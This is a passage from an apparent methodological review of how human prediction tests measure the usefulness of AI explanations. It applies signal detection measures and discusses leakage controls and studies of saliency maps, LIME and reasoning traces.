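Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, shows why the distinction matters with an example from face recognition. One person correctly identifies 84% of the faces they have seen before and 84% of the new ones. Another correctly identifies 98% of the old faces but 50% of the new ones. Their average scores are 84% and 74%, yet both have a d' of about 2. The second person's memory is equally good, but they say "old" more readily.

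For the prediction test, the formulas are

d' = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity)

c = [z(specificity) − z(sensitivity)] / 2

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. (Writers on signal detection often call d' "sensitivity", which is not the score of that name in the first formula.)

| | z(sensitivity) | z(specificity) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
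| No explanation | 1.05 | −0.45 | 0.60 | −0.75 |
| Full explanation | 0.80 | −0.15 | 0.65 | −0.48 |

Discrimination barely changed, but people's tendency to expect correct answers weakened considerably. If d' had stayed at 0.60 and only c had changed, sensitivity would have fallen to about 78% and specificity would have risen to about 43%. Accuracy at p = 1/3 would then have risen by 4.5 points, about four fifths of the total gain, so most of the gain came from people being more ready to expect errors.

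The published regression coefficients support the same conclusion without assuming a bell curve. The explanation changed the log-odds of a correct prediction by +0.49 on error trials and by −0.43 on the others. If it had changed only people's lean, the two numbers would be equal in size and opposite in sign. They add up to 0.06, which is the improvement in discrimination. Judging roughly from the confidence intervals, that improvement could easily be zero, whereas the change in c is about three to four times its standard error.

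Doing the same sum for each kind of explanation makes the saliency maps look less helpful. Their coefficients were +0.43 and −0.56, which add up to −0.13, so the maps seem to have made people more suspicious without improving their discrimination. Helpful examples had coefficients of +0.06 and +0.77, which add up to +0.83. This is a clear improvement, but only over random examples that were often misleading.

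Maps did better in the group's later experiments. In Yang and colleagues' 2022 test of their theory, the rates with and without maps imply that d' rose from about 0.64 to 0.88, and the break-even point is about p = 0.82. Folke and colleagues' figures for adversarial images also imply that maps improved discrimination, raising d' from about 1.2 to 1.6, while helpful examples reduced it to about 0.8. Those estimates are unreliable because people predicted nearly all the correct answers, and near 100% a small change in a rate changes z a lot. The two experiments also used the same photographs, so they aren't independent confirmations. Still, maps may well give people useful information about strange errors, even if they did little more than raise suspicion in the first experiment.

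### How much weight can d' and c bear?

Calculating d' from a group's average rates can understate how well its members discriminate when their rates differ. Suppose one participant scores 98% and 50% on the two kinds of trial, and another scores 50% and 98%. Each has a d' of about 2, but their average rate is 74% on both kinds, which gives a d' of only 1.3. People with the full explanation varied more than the control group, so averaging may have understated their discrimination more, and the true gain may be larger than 0.05.

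The remedy is to estimate d' and c for each participant, or to fit a multilevel model, which estimates individual and group values together. Samara, in *Signal detection theory with multilevel models for dyadic judgments*, recommends signal detection for binary judgements because raw accuracy mixes discrimination with bias and depends on base rates. Individual estimates fail for anyone who scores 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. The usual correction adds half a response to each count, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes for tests of how well people check AI-assisted work.

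The formulas also assume that impressions vary equally whether the classifier was right or wrong. The small gain in discrimination would disappear if impressions varied about 23% more when the classifier was right, and would roughly double if they varied 20% less. One pair of rates per group isn't enough to determine which is true, but confidence ratings could be, because they show how performance changes as the cut-off moves.

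Some researchers prefer measures that don't assume bell curves. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) proposes one, called A′, for systems that explain their recommendations. Wixted objects that any measure calculated from a single pair of rates implies a theory of how people decide, even if its supporters call it theory-free. On that view, A′ still makes assumptions that are harder to see.

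Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is a popular compromise. It equals accuracy at p = 1/2, so researchers can compare it across studies with different trial mixes. In the ImageNet experiment, it rose from 58.9% in the control group to 61.4% in the group with the full explanation. But it still depends on people's lean toward one answer. With a d' of 0.60 and no lean, the control group would have reached 61.7%. A brief warning about the classifier might have reduced the lean and raised this score as much as the examples and maps did.

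### A change in lean can be worth having

None of this makes the explanation useless. People who trust a system too much need to become more suspicious, and an explanation that achieves this has done something for them. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes over-reliance as a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict. The best criterion depends on how often the model errs and what the errors cost. With equal variances, it is

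best c = ln[k(1 − p) / p] / d'

If both kinds of wrong guess count equally and d' is 0.60, the best c for the experiment's mix of correct and wrong classifications is about +1.2, a strong lean towards expecting errors. The control group's c was −0.75, which would be best if the classifier were right about 61% of the time. By this standard, the explanation moved people in the right direction, but not nearly far enough. If the classifier were right 90% of the time (p = 0.9), the best c would be about −3.7. People should then trust it on practically every trial, and the same explanation would move them in the wrong direction.

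A control group that learned the true error rate but saw no examples or maps would help show whether people need an explanation for this. If that group did as well as the group given the full explanation, the explanation's content would seem to contribute little. Another group, shown maps from other photographs, would test whether any map at all makes people suspicious.

### The same split in recent work on oversight

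Researchers who study human oversight of AI also use signal detection, for similar reasons. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue that overseers must detect errors reliably, and that task, system and personal factors can affect their ability to detect errors or their tendency to report them. They also apply the idea to unfair outputs, where someone must first choose a standard of fairness to decide what counts as an error. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish error detection from the more demanding goal of "synergy", in which people intervene on faulty outputs and leave sound ones alone. High specificity might be enough for error detection, but synergy also requires high sensitivity.

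*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports the clearest experiment on how an AI system's design affects the criterion. Benk and Miller showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. One group worked alone. Three groups got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The recommendation came alone, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation.

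Accuracy and d' did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion, c, did. People who got a recommendation needed less evidence to say that a theme was present than people working alone. The shift in c was −0.19 for the recommendation by itself and −0.34 with an explanation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation showed no significant shift. People who knew more about the task discriminated better, but their knowledge had no effect on their criterion.

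The baseline criterion was 1.16, so people were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, and the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias" and treat it as a danger, but whether it is harmful depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, as in the ImageNet experiment. Each person judged only 20 sets, half of them in training. That is few for estimating d', so the study could have missed a modest difference in discrimination.

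The choice of score can even change which explanation ranks higher. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates whether a language model had correctly solved difficult science and mathematics problems. Each participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones. Some also saw the model's reasoning trace, the intermediate text it produces before answering. Others saw an explanation that argued both for and against the answer. Each of these two groups judged 60.4% of answers correctly, compared with 53.8% for people who saw only the solution.

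| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 60.9% | 46.7% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 44.8% | 0.58 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 53.1% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

The last three columns are new calculations from the published scores. They suggest that reasoning traces and two-sided explanations were about equally informative, and that reasoning traces also made people more inclined to accept an answer. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They also report two F-scores, which combine the share of right answers that people accept with the share of accepted answers that are right. The standard version, F1, is higher for the reasoning trace (.658 against .631). F0.5, which gives more weight to avoiding wrong answers,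 is higher for the two-sided explanation (.606 against .589). With 25 people per group and eight problems each, these differences are too small to show which explanation helped more.

Two studies of AI models that review other models' work also found changes in the criterion, but in opposite directions. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five models to check recommendations, and varied the length of the accompanying accounts of how another model had supposedly reached them. The reviewers caught at least 99% of the planted errors at every length. But as the accounts grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible reviewer rejected rose from 58% to 96%. Two frontier models barely changed.

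In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), plausible explanations made 14 AI judges more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, with no clear average change in how well they told the two apart. Explanations that did not match the answer pushed all 14 towards rejection. One likely reason the two studies differ is that the evidence of every error was always visible in Chen and colleagues' tasks, so a confident explanation was unlikely to hide one. Both studies show that an explanation can change verdicts a great deal without making errors easier to see, though neither shows how people would react.

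### What two options cannot separate

A better score can't recover information that the task never collected. On an error trial in the ImageNet experiment, choosing the true label means rejecting the classifier's answer, so

fidelity on error trials = 1 − first-order accuracy on error trials

This is why the published coefficients for saliency maps on these trials are exact opposites, +0.43 for fidelity and −0.43 for first-order accuracy. Both describe the same choices, but any choice that counts as a success under one score counts as a failure under the other. When the classifier is right, its answer is the true label, so the two scores are identical and both coefficients are −0.56.

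The drop in first-order accuracy is therefore not further evidence that maps made people consider a possible mistake, and it doesn't show that maps made people worse at recognising barns. For the full explanation, the same formula gives a drop from about 73% to 64%, although nobody asked these participants what the pictures showed.

Having only two options also makes errors easier to predict. A participant who recognises the barn and suspects a mistake has only "Flagpole" left to choose. They don't need to know that this classifier confuses barns with flagpoles, or why. With a third option, such as "Church", they would have to decide which mistake the classifier made. If every correct error prediction in the full-explanation group came from suspicion alone, participants would then be choosing between the two wrong labels at random, and specificity would fall from 44% to 22%. A smaller drop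 would be evidence that people knew something about which labels the classifier confuses.

The same limitation affects belief projection. A person who thinks "the AI sees what I see" and one who thinks "the AI is usually right" will both choose "Barn", but the second belief requires only ordinary confidence in technology, not projection in the psychological sense.

Yang and colleagues combine the two when they argue that people who project their beliefs will expect the classifier to be highly accurate, because people are good at recognising images themselves. At one point they also use the control group's predictions about the classifier as a stand-in for what people themselves thought the pictures showed. They justify this by people's tendency to project, so they assume one of the things the experiment set out to test. The 2022 theory has the same problem, because its prior comes from predictions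 about the AI, and Yang and colleagues tested projection by checking whether people expected the AI to be mostly correct.

To separate the two beliefs, researchers have to record each participant's own answer, and even that may not be enough. If someone mistakes a silky terrier for a Yorkshire terrier, both beliefs lead them to predict that the AI will answer "Yorkshire terrier". The predictions should differ if the experimenter records the participant's answer, reveals the correct breed and only then asks for the prediction. A person who thinks the AI sees as they do should still predict "Yorkshire terrier", while a person who thinks it is usually right should predict "silky terrier". Researchers can also use questions without a correct answer, as He and colleagues did when they asked people to predict a chatbot's generosity.

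People who overestimate the classifier's reliability may only need to learn its error rate. There is a much better reason to show a saliency map to people who think the classifier processes pictures as they do, because they need to learn how its processing differs from theirs.

### Choosing and reporting a score

No single score suits every purpose, and each can mislead in its own way.

| Score | What it is good for | How it can mislead |
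|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Predicting performance at a known error rate | The trial mix can reverse the result |
| Sensitivity | Showing whether people needlessly doubt correct answers | Trusting every answer earns 100% |
| Specificity | Showing whether people anticipate errors | Expecting an error every time earns 100% |
| First-order accuracy | Comparing choices with the truth | It reflects people's own view only if someone asks for that view |
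| Balanced accuracy | Comparing studies with different trial mixes | It can rise through a change in lean alone |
| Cost-weighted score | Deciding whether to use an explanation in a particular setting | The result depends on costs that people may dispute |
| d' | Measuring how well people tell errors from correct answers | It requires assumptions about variability, and people can do well by sensing which pictures are hard |
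| c | Measuring trust or suspicion | No value is best for every error rate and set of costs |

A high d' does not prove a good mental model either. The control group reached 0.60 without any explanation, perhaps because some photographs look difficult.

Researchers can spare readers most of these problems by publishing the counts for all four outcomes in every condition, ideally for each participant. Anyone can then calculate the other scores and decide how much weight to give each kind of mistake. Researchers should also state the trial mix and what participants knew about it, how they chose the second option, and whether they recorded participants' own answers. If they claim that an explanation is useful in practice, they should state the classifier error rate they assume and how serious they consider each kind of mistake. If both kinds are equally serious, the full explanation in the ImageNet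 experiment is useful only if the classifier is right less than about 64% of the time.

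## Text and tables: ruling out ways to score well without understanding

Participants in the ImageNet experiment would have scored higher by expecting an error on every trial than they did with the full explanation, and a prediction test should not reward that kind of guess. Hase and Bansal had addressed this problem a year earlier, in 2020, using sentences and table rows instead of photographs, and later researchers have reused large parts of their design.

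### Two tests and five explanations

The study used two classifiers, each of which chose between two answers. One labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The other used records from the Adult dataset, a standard table of census data, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Both were small neural networks, much simpler than today's language models. They were right on about 81% of reviews and 83% of records.

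The participants were 32 undergraduates, all required to have taken at least one course in computer science or statistics because some explanations involved probabilities. They worked in person, and some returned for a second session with new data and a new kind of explanation. Together they completed 39 tests and gave 2,166 responses.

The forward simulation test had four rounds:

1. Participants studied 16 examples with their true labels and the model's answers.
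2. They predicted the model's answers to 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They went back over the same 16 examples, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the answers to the same new inputs again, without explanations.

Participants could not look back at the examples while predicting. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's answer to each edited input twice. The first time, they knew only the original input, its true label and the model's answer to it. The second time, they also had an explanation of that answer. In both tests, the main score is the change in accuracy between the two rounds of prediction.

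Each participant worked with one of five kinds of explanation:

- LIME fits a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour around one input. Participants saw five words or table entries with their weights, plus the model's predicted output.
- Anchor searches for a short if-then rule that gives the same answer for most similar inputs, such as "if the review contains this word, the answer is positive".
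- The prototype method classifies an input by its closest match among a set of stored cases. Participants saw that case and up to six features that mattered to the match.
- The decision-boundary method edits an input step by step until the model's answer flips, and displays the steps.
- The composite method combines the other four.

The prototype method is itself a classifier, so participants who used it were predicting a different model from everyone else. Its accuracy was almost the same, but the difference in models slightly confounds comparisons with the other methods.

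### What each control prevents

Hase and Bansal were the first to combine four controls in one study. One control was to show people explanations for one set of items and test them on another, so nobody could work out the model's answer from its explanation. Three earlier studies had used the same items for both.

They also measured how well people predicted after seeing the examples without explanations. Without this baseline, they would also credit the explanations with what people learned from the sixteen examples alone. Before seeing any explanation, the students already predicted 62.7% of the answers about reviews and 70.7% of those about incomes.

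The third control deals with belief projection. On a random sample of reviews, a participant who ignored the model and named the true sentiment would score about 81%. Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. With this balance, a participant who always names the true label, always expects an error or always answers "positive" scores 50%. In the counterfactual test, half of the edits changed the model's answer, so a participant who always predicts a change also scores 50%. Unlike the ImageNet participants, these students knew the proportions.

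Finally, participants had to answer every item. If an Anchor rule covered only reviews containing the word "masterpiece", participants who could skip the rest would answer just a few items and get nearly all of them right. The rule would then score very well, even though it would be useless for most reviews.

Balancing by model correctness has since turned out to be a weaker safeguard than it seems. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* used language models as stand-ins for human participants. On several balanced datasets, they predicted more than 70% of a classifier's answers from the task description and class names, without explanations or examples. Even a participant who predicts all of the classifier's correct answers must also predict 40% of its errors to reach 70%. The language models probably scored this well because they often made the same mistakes as the classifier, for example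 on sarcastic reviews. The paper recommends using harder or unfamiliar tasks and including an even larger share of errors. Its stand-ins were fairly small models that did not reason step by step, so people may rely on this shortcut more or less than the models did.

### How an explanation can give away the answer

Suppose a participant has to predict the model's answer to a new review and can see the LIME output for that review. The output includes the model's predicted probability, so the participant can copy the answer without learning anything about the model, a problem researchers call answer leakage.

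An explanation can reveal the model's answer in ways much less obvious than a printed probability. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe a method that highlights the first word of a text if the answer is 0 and the second word if it is 1. The highlights don't show why the model chose its answer, yet anyone who works out the rule will predict perfectly. Like Hase and Bansal, Pruthi and colleagues address this by showing explanations only during training.

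That remedy doesn't suit explanations that make sense only beside the item they explain. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, still show observers the explanation but adjust the score. They count an explanation as leaking if an observer can name the model's answer from the explanation alone. In one of their examples, the question is what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. The explanation's conclusion, that such runners are "likely to be exhausted", points straight to the option "exhaustion". Leakage is not necessarily a fault, since explanations written by people leaked on about 85% of items in one dataset and 97% in another.

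For each group of items, leaking and non-leaking, they compute how much the explanation improves prediction over the input alone. The adjusted score is the plain average of the two:

adjusted score = ½ × (gain on leaking items + gain on non-leaking items)

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. These 80 raise accuracy on their items by 35 points, while the other 20 lower it by 5. The ordinary gain is 27 points, but the adjusted gain is 15. The adjustment mainly stops a method from scoring high by leaking more often. It is partial, because some of the 35-point gain may still come from copying the answer.

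Hiding the names of the classes doesn't solve the problem either. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* tested this by replacing names such as "surgeon" with generic labels. A deliberately empty explanation, which paired Class_0 with the concept "surgeon", then gave the stand-in a higher score than any real method that explained the classifier through concepts. The paper recommends including an empty explanation like this in any such test to show how much of the score can come from leakage.

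By these standards, the ImageNet experiment was open to leakage, since participants saw explanations of the photograph they were judging. If the explanations did reveal the answer, they did so poorly, because people still missed more than half of the errors. Showing explanations at test is also reasonable because people need some idea of what a saliency map means to work out an answer from it. But success then shows that they can interpret that map, not that they could predict the AI's classification of the next photograph without one.

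### Results from reviews and incomes

The table gives the change in accuracy after explanations, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The first two columns of results combine both kinds of test, and the last two combine both kinds of data, so the same responses appear twice.

| | Reviews | Incomes | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +11.25 ± 8.83 | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
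| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | +9.53 ± 8.55 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

Only two of the twenty results are statistically significant: LIME on incomes (p = .014) and prototypes in the counterfactual test (p = .032). If no explanation had any effect, about one in twenty results would still be significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Neither result would remain significant after correcting for just the ten comparisons in its half of the table.

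Participants rated LIME highest and the composite second for both kinds of data, although the composite's gain on incomes was close to zero. As with the film reviews, higher ratings were not clearly associated with better predictions on incomes (the interval for a rating of 5 instead of 4 runs from −2.6 to +5.3 points).

One counterfactual item shows that an explanation can describe a model's answer without helping people predict what the model will do. The model gave a positive label to "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" and a negative label to the edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events." Only 7 of 13 responses were correct after explanations, and no explanation method improved accuracy.

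Anchor's rule for the original sentence depended on the word "bittersweet", which the edit had removed, so the rule no longer applied. LIME listed five words with weights below 0.04, compared with a starting value of 0.91. The list included the changed words, but such small weights gave no reason to expect the answer to flip. The prototype was a positive review of another film, with no words marked as important. These explanations may all be accurate for the original sentence, but participants needed to know which changes would reverse the answer. The edited sentence is also close to nonsense, because software had swapped words for others with related meanings. A model has to give some answer to such a sentence, but people's success at predicting it may be a poor guide to how they would do with real reviews.

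### Wide intervals, practice and memory

Hase and Bansal rightly urge caution about their results because the intervals are wide. Each combination of data and method needed only three complete tests, so most of the estimates rest on very few people. With intervals of about ±9 points, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain only if that gain were around 13 points. The full explanation in the ImageNet experiment would have raised accuracy by an estimated 2.5 points at the same even mix of right and wrong answers. Hase and Bansal's study would almost certainly have missed an effect of that size, so "no clear effect" in their results is not evidence that an explanation is useless.

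The before-and-after design also has a weakness, because practice could account for some of the improvement that Hase and Bansal attribute to the explanations. In the forward test, people studied the examples twice and predicted the same items twice. A group that repeated all four rounds without explanations would have shown how much of the improvement came from practice. The design remains popular, and recent studies of language models' explanations, including *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), also compare predictions with and without the explanation.

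*An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) reused the four-round forward test with 36 people trained in computer science, who predicted whether a detector would attribute a text to a human or a machine. LIME again got the best ratings, but this time people's accuracy fell from 74.1% to 64.4% after they saw its explanations (p = .006), which practice can't explain. Anchor and SHAP, another method that scores each word's importance, made no significant difference. The result supports Hase and Bansal's warning about ratings and suggests that their good result for LIME is specific to tables. Schoenegger and colleagues balanced the items by the detector's answer rather than by whether it was right, so participants who were good at spotting machine-written text had an advantage in both rounds.

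*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), which replaced the students with a software agent, appears to confirm LIME's success on tables. After 16 training examples, the agent scored 94.2% with LIME and 89.2% with Anchor. The students' scores had the same order, at about 82% and 76%. Unlike the students in the forward test, though, the agent received the explanation of each test item, so it may simply have learned to read the answer off the explanation.

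Some students told Hase and Bansal that they struggled to remember what they had learned when they had to predict. That may be why prototypes seemed to help only in the counterfactual test, where the explanation stayed on the screen. *Rules or Weights?* later tested the effect of memory directly. Its 340 participants learned either a small decision tree or a list of weights, then predicted a model's classifications of mushrooms or wines from six attributes. With the tree in view, people predicted 78.7% of answers correctly for mushrooms and 74.8% for wines, but from memory they predicted only 63.9% for each. Weights were no harder to use from memory than in view. A forward test that hides explanations therefore puts rules at a disadvantage, although displaying the explanations risks leakage.

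The same study supports Hase and Bansal's finding that a method can succeed with one kind of data and fail with another. When participants could see the explanation, the tree was clearly better than the weights for mushrooms (78.7% against 65.6%). When they worked from memory, the weights were better for wines (72.3% against 63.9%).

### Letting people edit the input

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) addressed the memory problem differently, by giving people one test item after every two training items. Participants guessed whether a classifier would call a hotel review genuine or fake. They then had up to three minutes to experiment by rewriting the review so that the classifier became less confident or changed its answer. The classifier's answer and confidence updated as they typed. During training, highlights showed which words mattered most.

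The study had 173 participants, about 25 in each of seven groups, who worked through 20 training and 10 test reviews in 90 minutes. They made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so each saw the classifier's response to about 225 texts. One classifier was a simple weighted sum of word counts, and the other was BERT, a neural language model. Both were right nearly 90% of the time, so anyone who could spot fake reviews could usually have predicted the classifier's answer without understanding how it worked. But people can spot fake hotel reviews only about 60% of the time, so most participants could not rely on this method.

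None of the explanations clearly improved prediction. People without explanations correctly predicted 57.1% of BERT's answers, and those with LIME predicted 56.4%. Even the exact word weights of the simple classifier made almost no difference (54.5% against 53.1%). The BERT figures are about what people would score by giving their own opinion of each review. For example, if their errors are unrelated, someone who judges 60% of reviews correctly will agree with a classifier that judges 90% correctly on about 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of reviews.

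Editing gave a different result. Arora and colleagues trained a simple word-weight model to imitate BERT, then showed one group that model's highlights and a list of its 20 strongest words for each answer. When tested without either aid, this group flipped BERT's answer on 31.6% of reviews, compared with 12.4% for people who had never had explanations. The estimated gain was 18.7 points (95% confidence interval 10.8 to 26.6). LIME did not help. Arora and colleagues also report a significant benefit from showing people the simple classifier's own weights. At test, these people reduced its confidence by about 3 points more, but this result is less certain because the interval, −0.2 to 6.0, includes zero.

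The group with the word list predicted only 55.7% of BERT's answers, fewer than the group with no explanation. So people can know something useful about a model and still fail a prediction test. Knowing a few words that push the model one way may be enough to flip an answer, but predicting one requires weighing everything in the review. Participants could also score well on editing without understanding the model, by trying one listed word after another and watching the confidence fall. But the comparison group had the same live feedback, so trial and error alone doesn't explain the gap in editing scores.

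In *Rules or Weights?*, participants tried to flip a model's answer by changing a single attribute. For wines, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with a decision tree. For mushrooms, the success rates did not differ significantly. The wine result fits the success of word weights in 2021, although the newer study had no group that never saw an explanation.

### Experienced users and a map built to leak

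In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) deliberately included leakage, which most researchers try to keep out of their tests. To find out how much any saliency map could help, they used two standard methods, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, and also drew "oracle" maps by simple rules designed to point to the right response.

They recruited 43 people with some machine-learning experience, excluded one, and divided the rest among seven groups. Each participant studied 32 examples for each of two tasks about networks that detect trains and buses in photographs. In one task, participants chose which of two networks was more likely to classify a photograph correctly. One of the networks had learned from mislabelled pictures and in effect detected cars. In the other task, a counterfactual simulation, participants saw a network's answer to a photograph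 and predicted whether that answer would change after a large part of the photograph was blurred. Each task had 12 questions about individual photographs.

| | Choosing the better network | Predicting the effect of blurring |
|---|---|---|
| No maps | 67.8% ± 9.7 | 56.9% ± 11.5 |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% ± 9.1 | 65.3% ± 12.3 |
| SmoothGrad, examples and questions | 48.9% ± 10.4 | 63.3% ± 11.2 |
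| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% ± 8.9 | 63.1% ± 10.4 |
| Grad-CAM, examples and questions | 66.7% ± 9.8 | 58.3% ± 11.5 |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% ± 9.3 | 54.2% ± 11.6 |
| Oracle, examples and questions | 75.6% ± 8.9 | 68.1% ± 10.8 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, no group differed significantly from the one without maps. The group that came closest did worse, and it could still see SmoothGrad maps during the questions about which network to choose (p = .010, against a threshold of .0083). Leakage inflates a score only if people notice the pattern and trust it. In the network-choice task, the oracle maps always indicated the right choice, but people who could see them still got about a quarter of the questions wrong.

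Im and colleagues' sample was too small to detect even quite large improvements, not just the very small ones they mention. With about six people per group, an 11-point gain from the oracle maps in the blurring task was not significant (p = .171). The study is therefore better evidence that saliency maps are hard to read than that they don't help.

Participants' written descriptions of the networks were more revealing. In the blurring task, a network that detected no train or bus in a photograph never detected one after blurring. Of the people without maps, 83% mentioned this, compared with 33% of those with oracle maps and 12.5% of those with ordinary ones. The maps seem to have distracted people from a simple and useful pattern. When people had maps only for the examples, 39% said they matched new pictures to similar ones they had studied. When the maps stayed on the screen, fewer than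 6% said this, and most described reading each map by itself.

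## Images: comparing explanation methods by how well people predict the model

Im and colleagues had about six people per group, too few to rank one kind of saliency map above another. A year earlier, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) had compared six kinds by testing 1,150 people recruited from Mechanical Turk. They counted a map as useful if studying it helped people predict the classifier's answers to new photographs.

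### Studying with maps, predicting without them

Each participant worked with one pair of categories. They studied five photographs with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones, and did this three times. Most groups saw a map on every photograph they studied, but the test photographs had none. Participants could look back at the five studied photographs during the test, so they did not have to rely on memory as Hase and Bansal's students did. Each person saw only one kind of map or none, so practice cannot explain differences between groups.

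*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* excluded from its analysis anyone who failed a practice round, a quiz on the instructions or a repeated item in the tests, according to its appendix. The results cover the remaining 723 people, all of whom had already used maps successfully during practice.

The three pairs of categories stood for three uses of explanations:

- Huskies and wolves, to test whether people could detect a bias. The classifier went by the background, such as snow or grass, and was wrong on half of the photographs.
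- Leaves from the birch and spindle families, to test whether people could pick up an expert's strategy. Few non-botanists can tell these leaves apart.
- Red foxes and kit foxes from ImageNet, to test whether people could understand failures. ResNet-50 confused the two so often that half of the trials could be errors.

The score is a ratio:

usefulness = accuracy after studying with maps / accuracy after studying without maps

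Four of the six methods start from the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change to each pixel would affect the classifier's score for a category. The simplest method shows the gradient unaltered, and SmoothGrad averages it over noisy copies of the photograph to remove speckle. Occlusion covers one patch at a time and records how the score changes. Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network, where only a coarse grid of the image remains. An asterisk marks a significant improvement over no maps.

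| | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM raised average accuracy on huskies and wolves from 61.6% to 82.5%, a far larger gain than any in the ImageNet experiment. This is good evidence that a map can teach people a simple rule they then apply on their own. The model misclassified the animal in half of the trials, so participants could not have reached 82.5% by naming the animal.

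The evidence from the leaves is weaker because Colin and colleagues did not balance those trials, reasoning that lay people would not know the plants. But a participant who learned to tell the two families apart during the study phase would predict the classifier well whenever it was right. Participants may have learned from the maps how to identify the plants as well as something about the classifier.

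A ratio also makes the three columns hard to compare. People without maps predicted 75.2% of the answers about leaves, so even perfect predictions would have scored only 1.33, just below Grad-CAM's score on huskies.

The scores in the first row (0.95, 1.02 and 0.94) show that merely having a map did not help. Colin and colleagues conclude from them that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the scores hardly support that.

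### Why did the maps fail on the foxes?

No map improved predictions about foxes, and Colin and colleagues examined three possible reasons. The first was the correctness of the explanations, which they assessed with a common computed measure called Deletion. It blanks out pixels in the map's order of importance and records how fast the classifier's score falls. If the map is correct, the score should fall quickly. Correctness by this measure did not explain the failure on foxes, and on the other two pairs some of the least useful methods had the best Deletion scores. Two similar measures predicted usefulness no better. With only six methods per pair, the study could easily have missed a moderate link between correctness and usefulness. Baer and colleagues later tested the question more directly by varying how correct the maps were.

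Colin and colleagues estimated a map's simplicity from how well it compresses as a JPEG file. Simpler maps tended to be more useful for images of huskies and wolves, but not clearly for images of leaves.

Colin and colleagues favour the explanation that a map shows which parts of an image the classifier used, but not which features of those parts mattered. If the map highlights the ears of both foxes, people still don't know whether the classifier uses their shape, width or colour. To test this, they used software to measure how similar the highlighted patches from the two categories looked. The fox patches scored between 0.378 and 0.41, and the husky and wolf patches no higher than 0.309. They suggest that maps may stop being useful beyond some degree of similarity.

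The study's figures for leaves contradict a fixed threshold. Patches from Integrated Gradients scored 0.411 on the leaves, slightly above every method on the foxes, yet its maps significantly improved prediction. The idea that maps lack "what" information is still plausible, but three pairs of categories that differ in many other ways aren't enough to establish it.

The best method also depended on the pair. The appendix suggests that Grad-CAM's coarse blobs suit large features such as snow, while plain gradients suit fine ones such as leaf veins. The two methods' scores differ clearly for huskies and wolves, but by only 0.03 for leaves.

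### Four options instead of two

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) instead left the explanations on the screen during the test. They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. In the main task, participants saw a photograph, often of a bird, and four explanations, each showing the model's evidence for a different category without naming it. Participants had to pick the explanation for the photograph's true category. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

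Kim and colleagues sum up the result as 40% accuracy, which is close to a plain average over their methods and over right and wrong model answers. It is not a fidelity score, because the question was about the truth. It also sounds worse than it is to anyone used to two options. Suppose a participant knows the answer on a share k of trials and guesses on the rest. With m options, the expected score is

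score = k + (1 − k) / m

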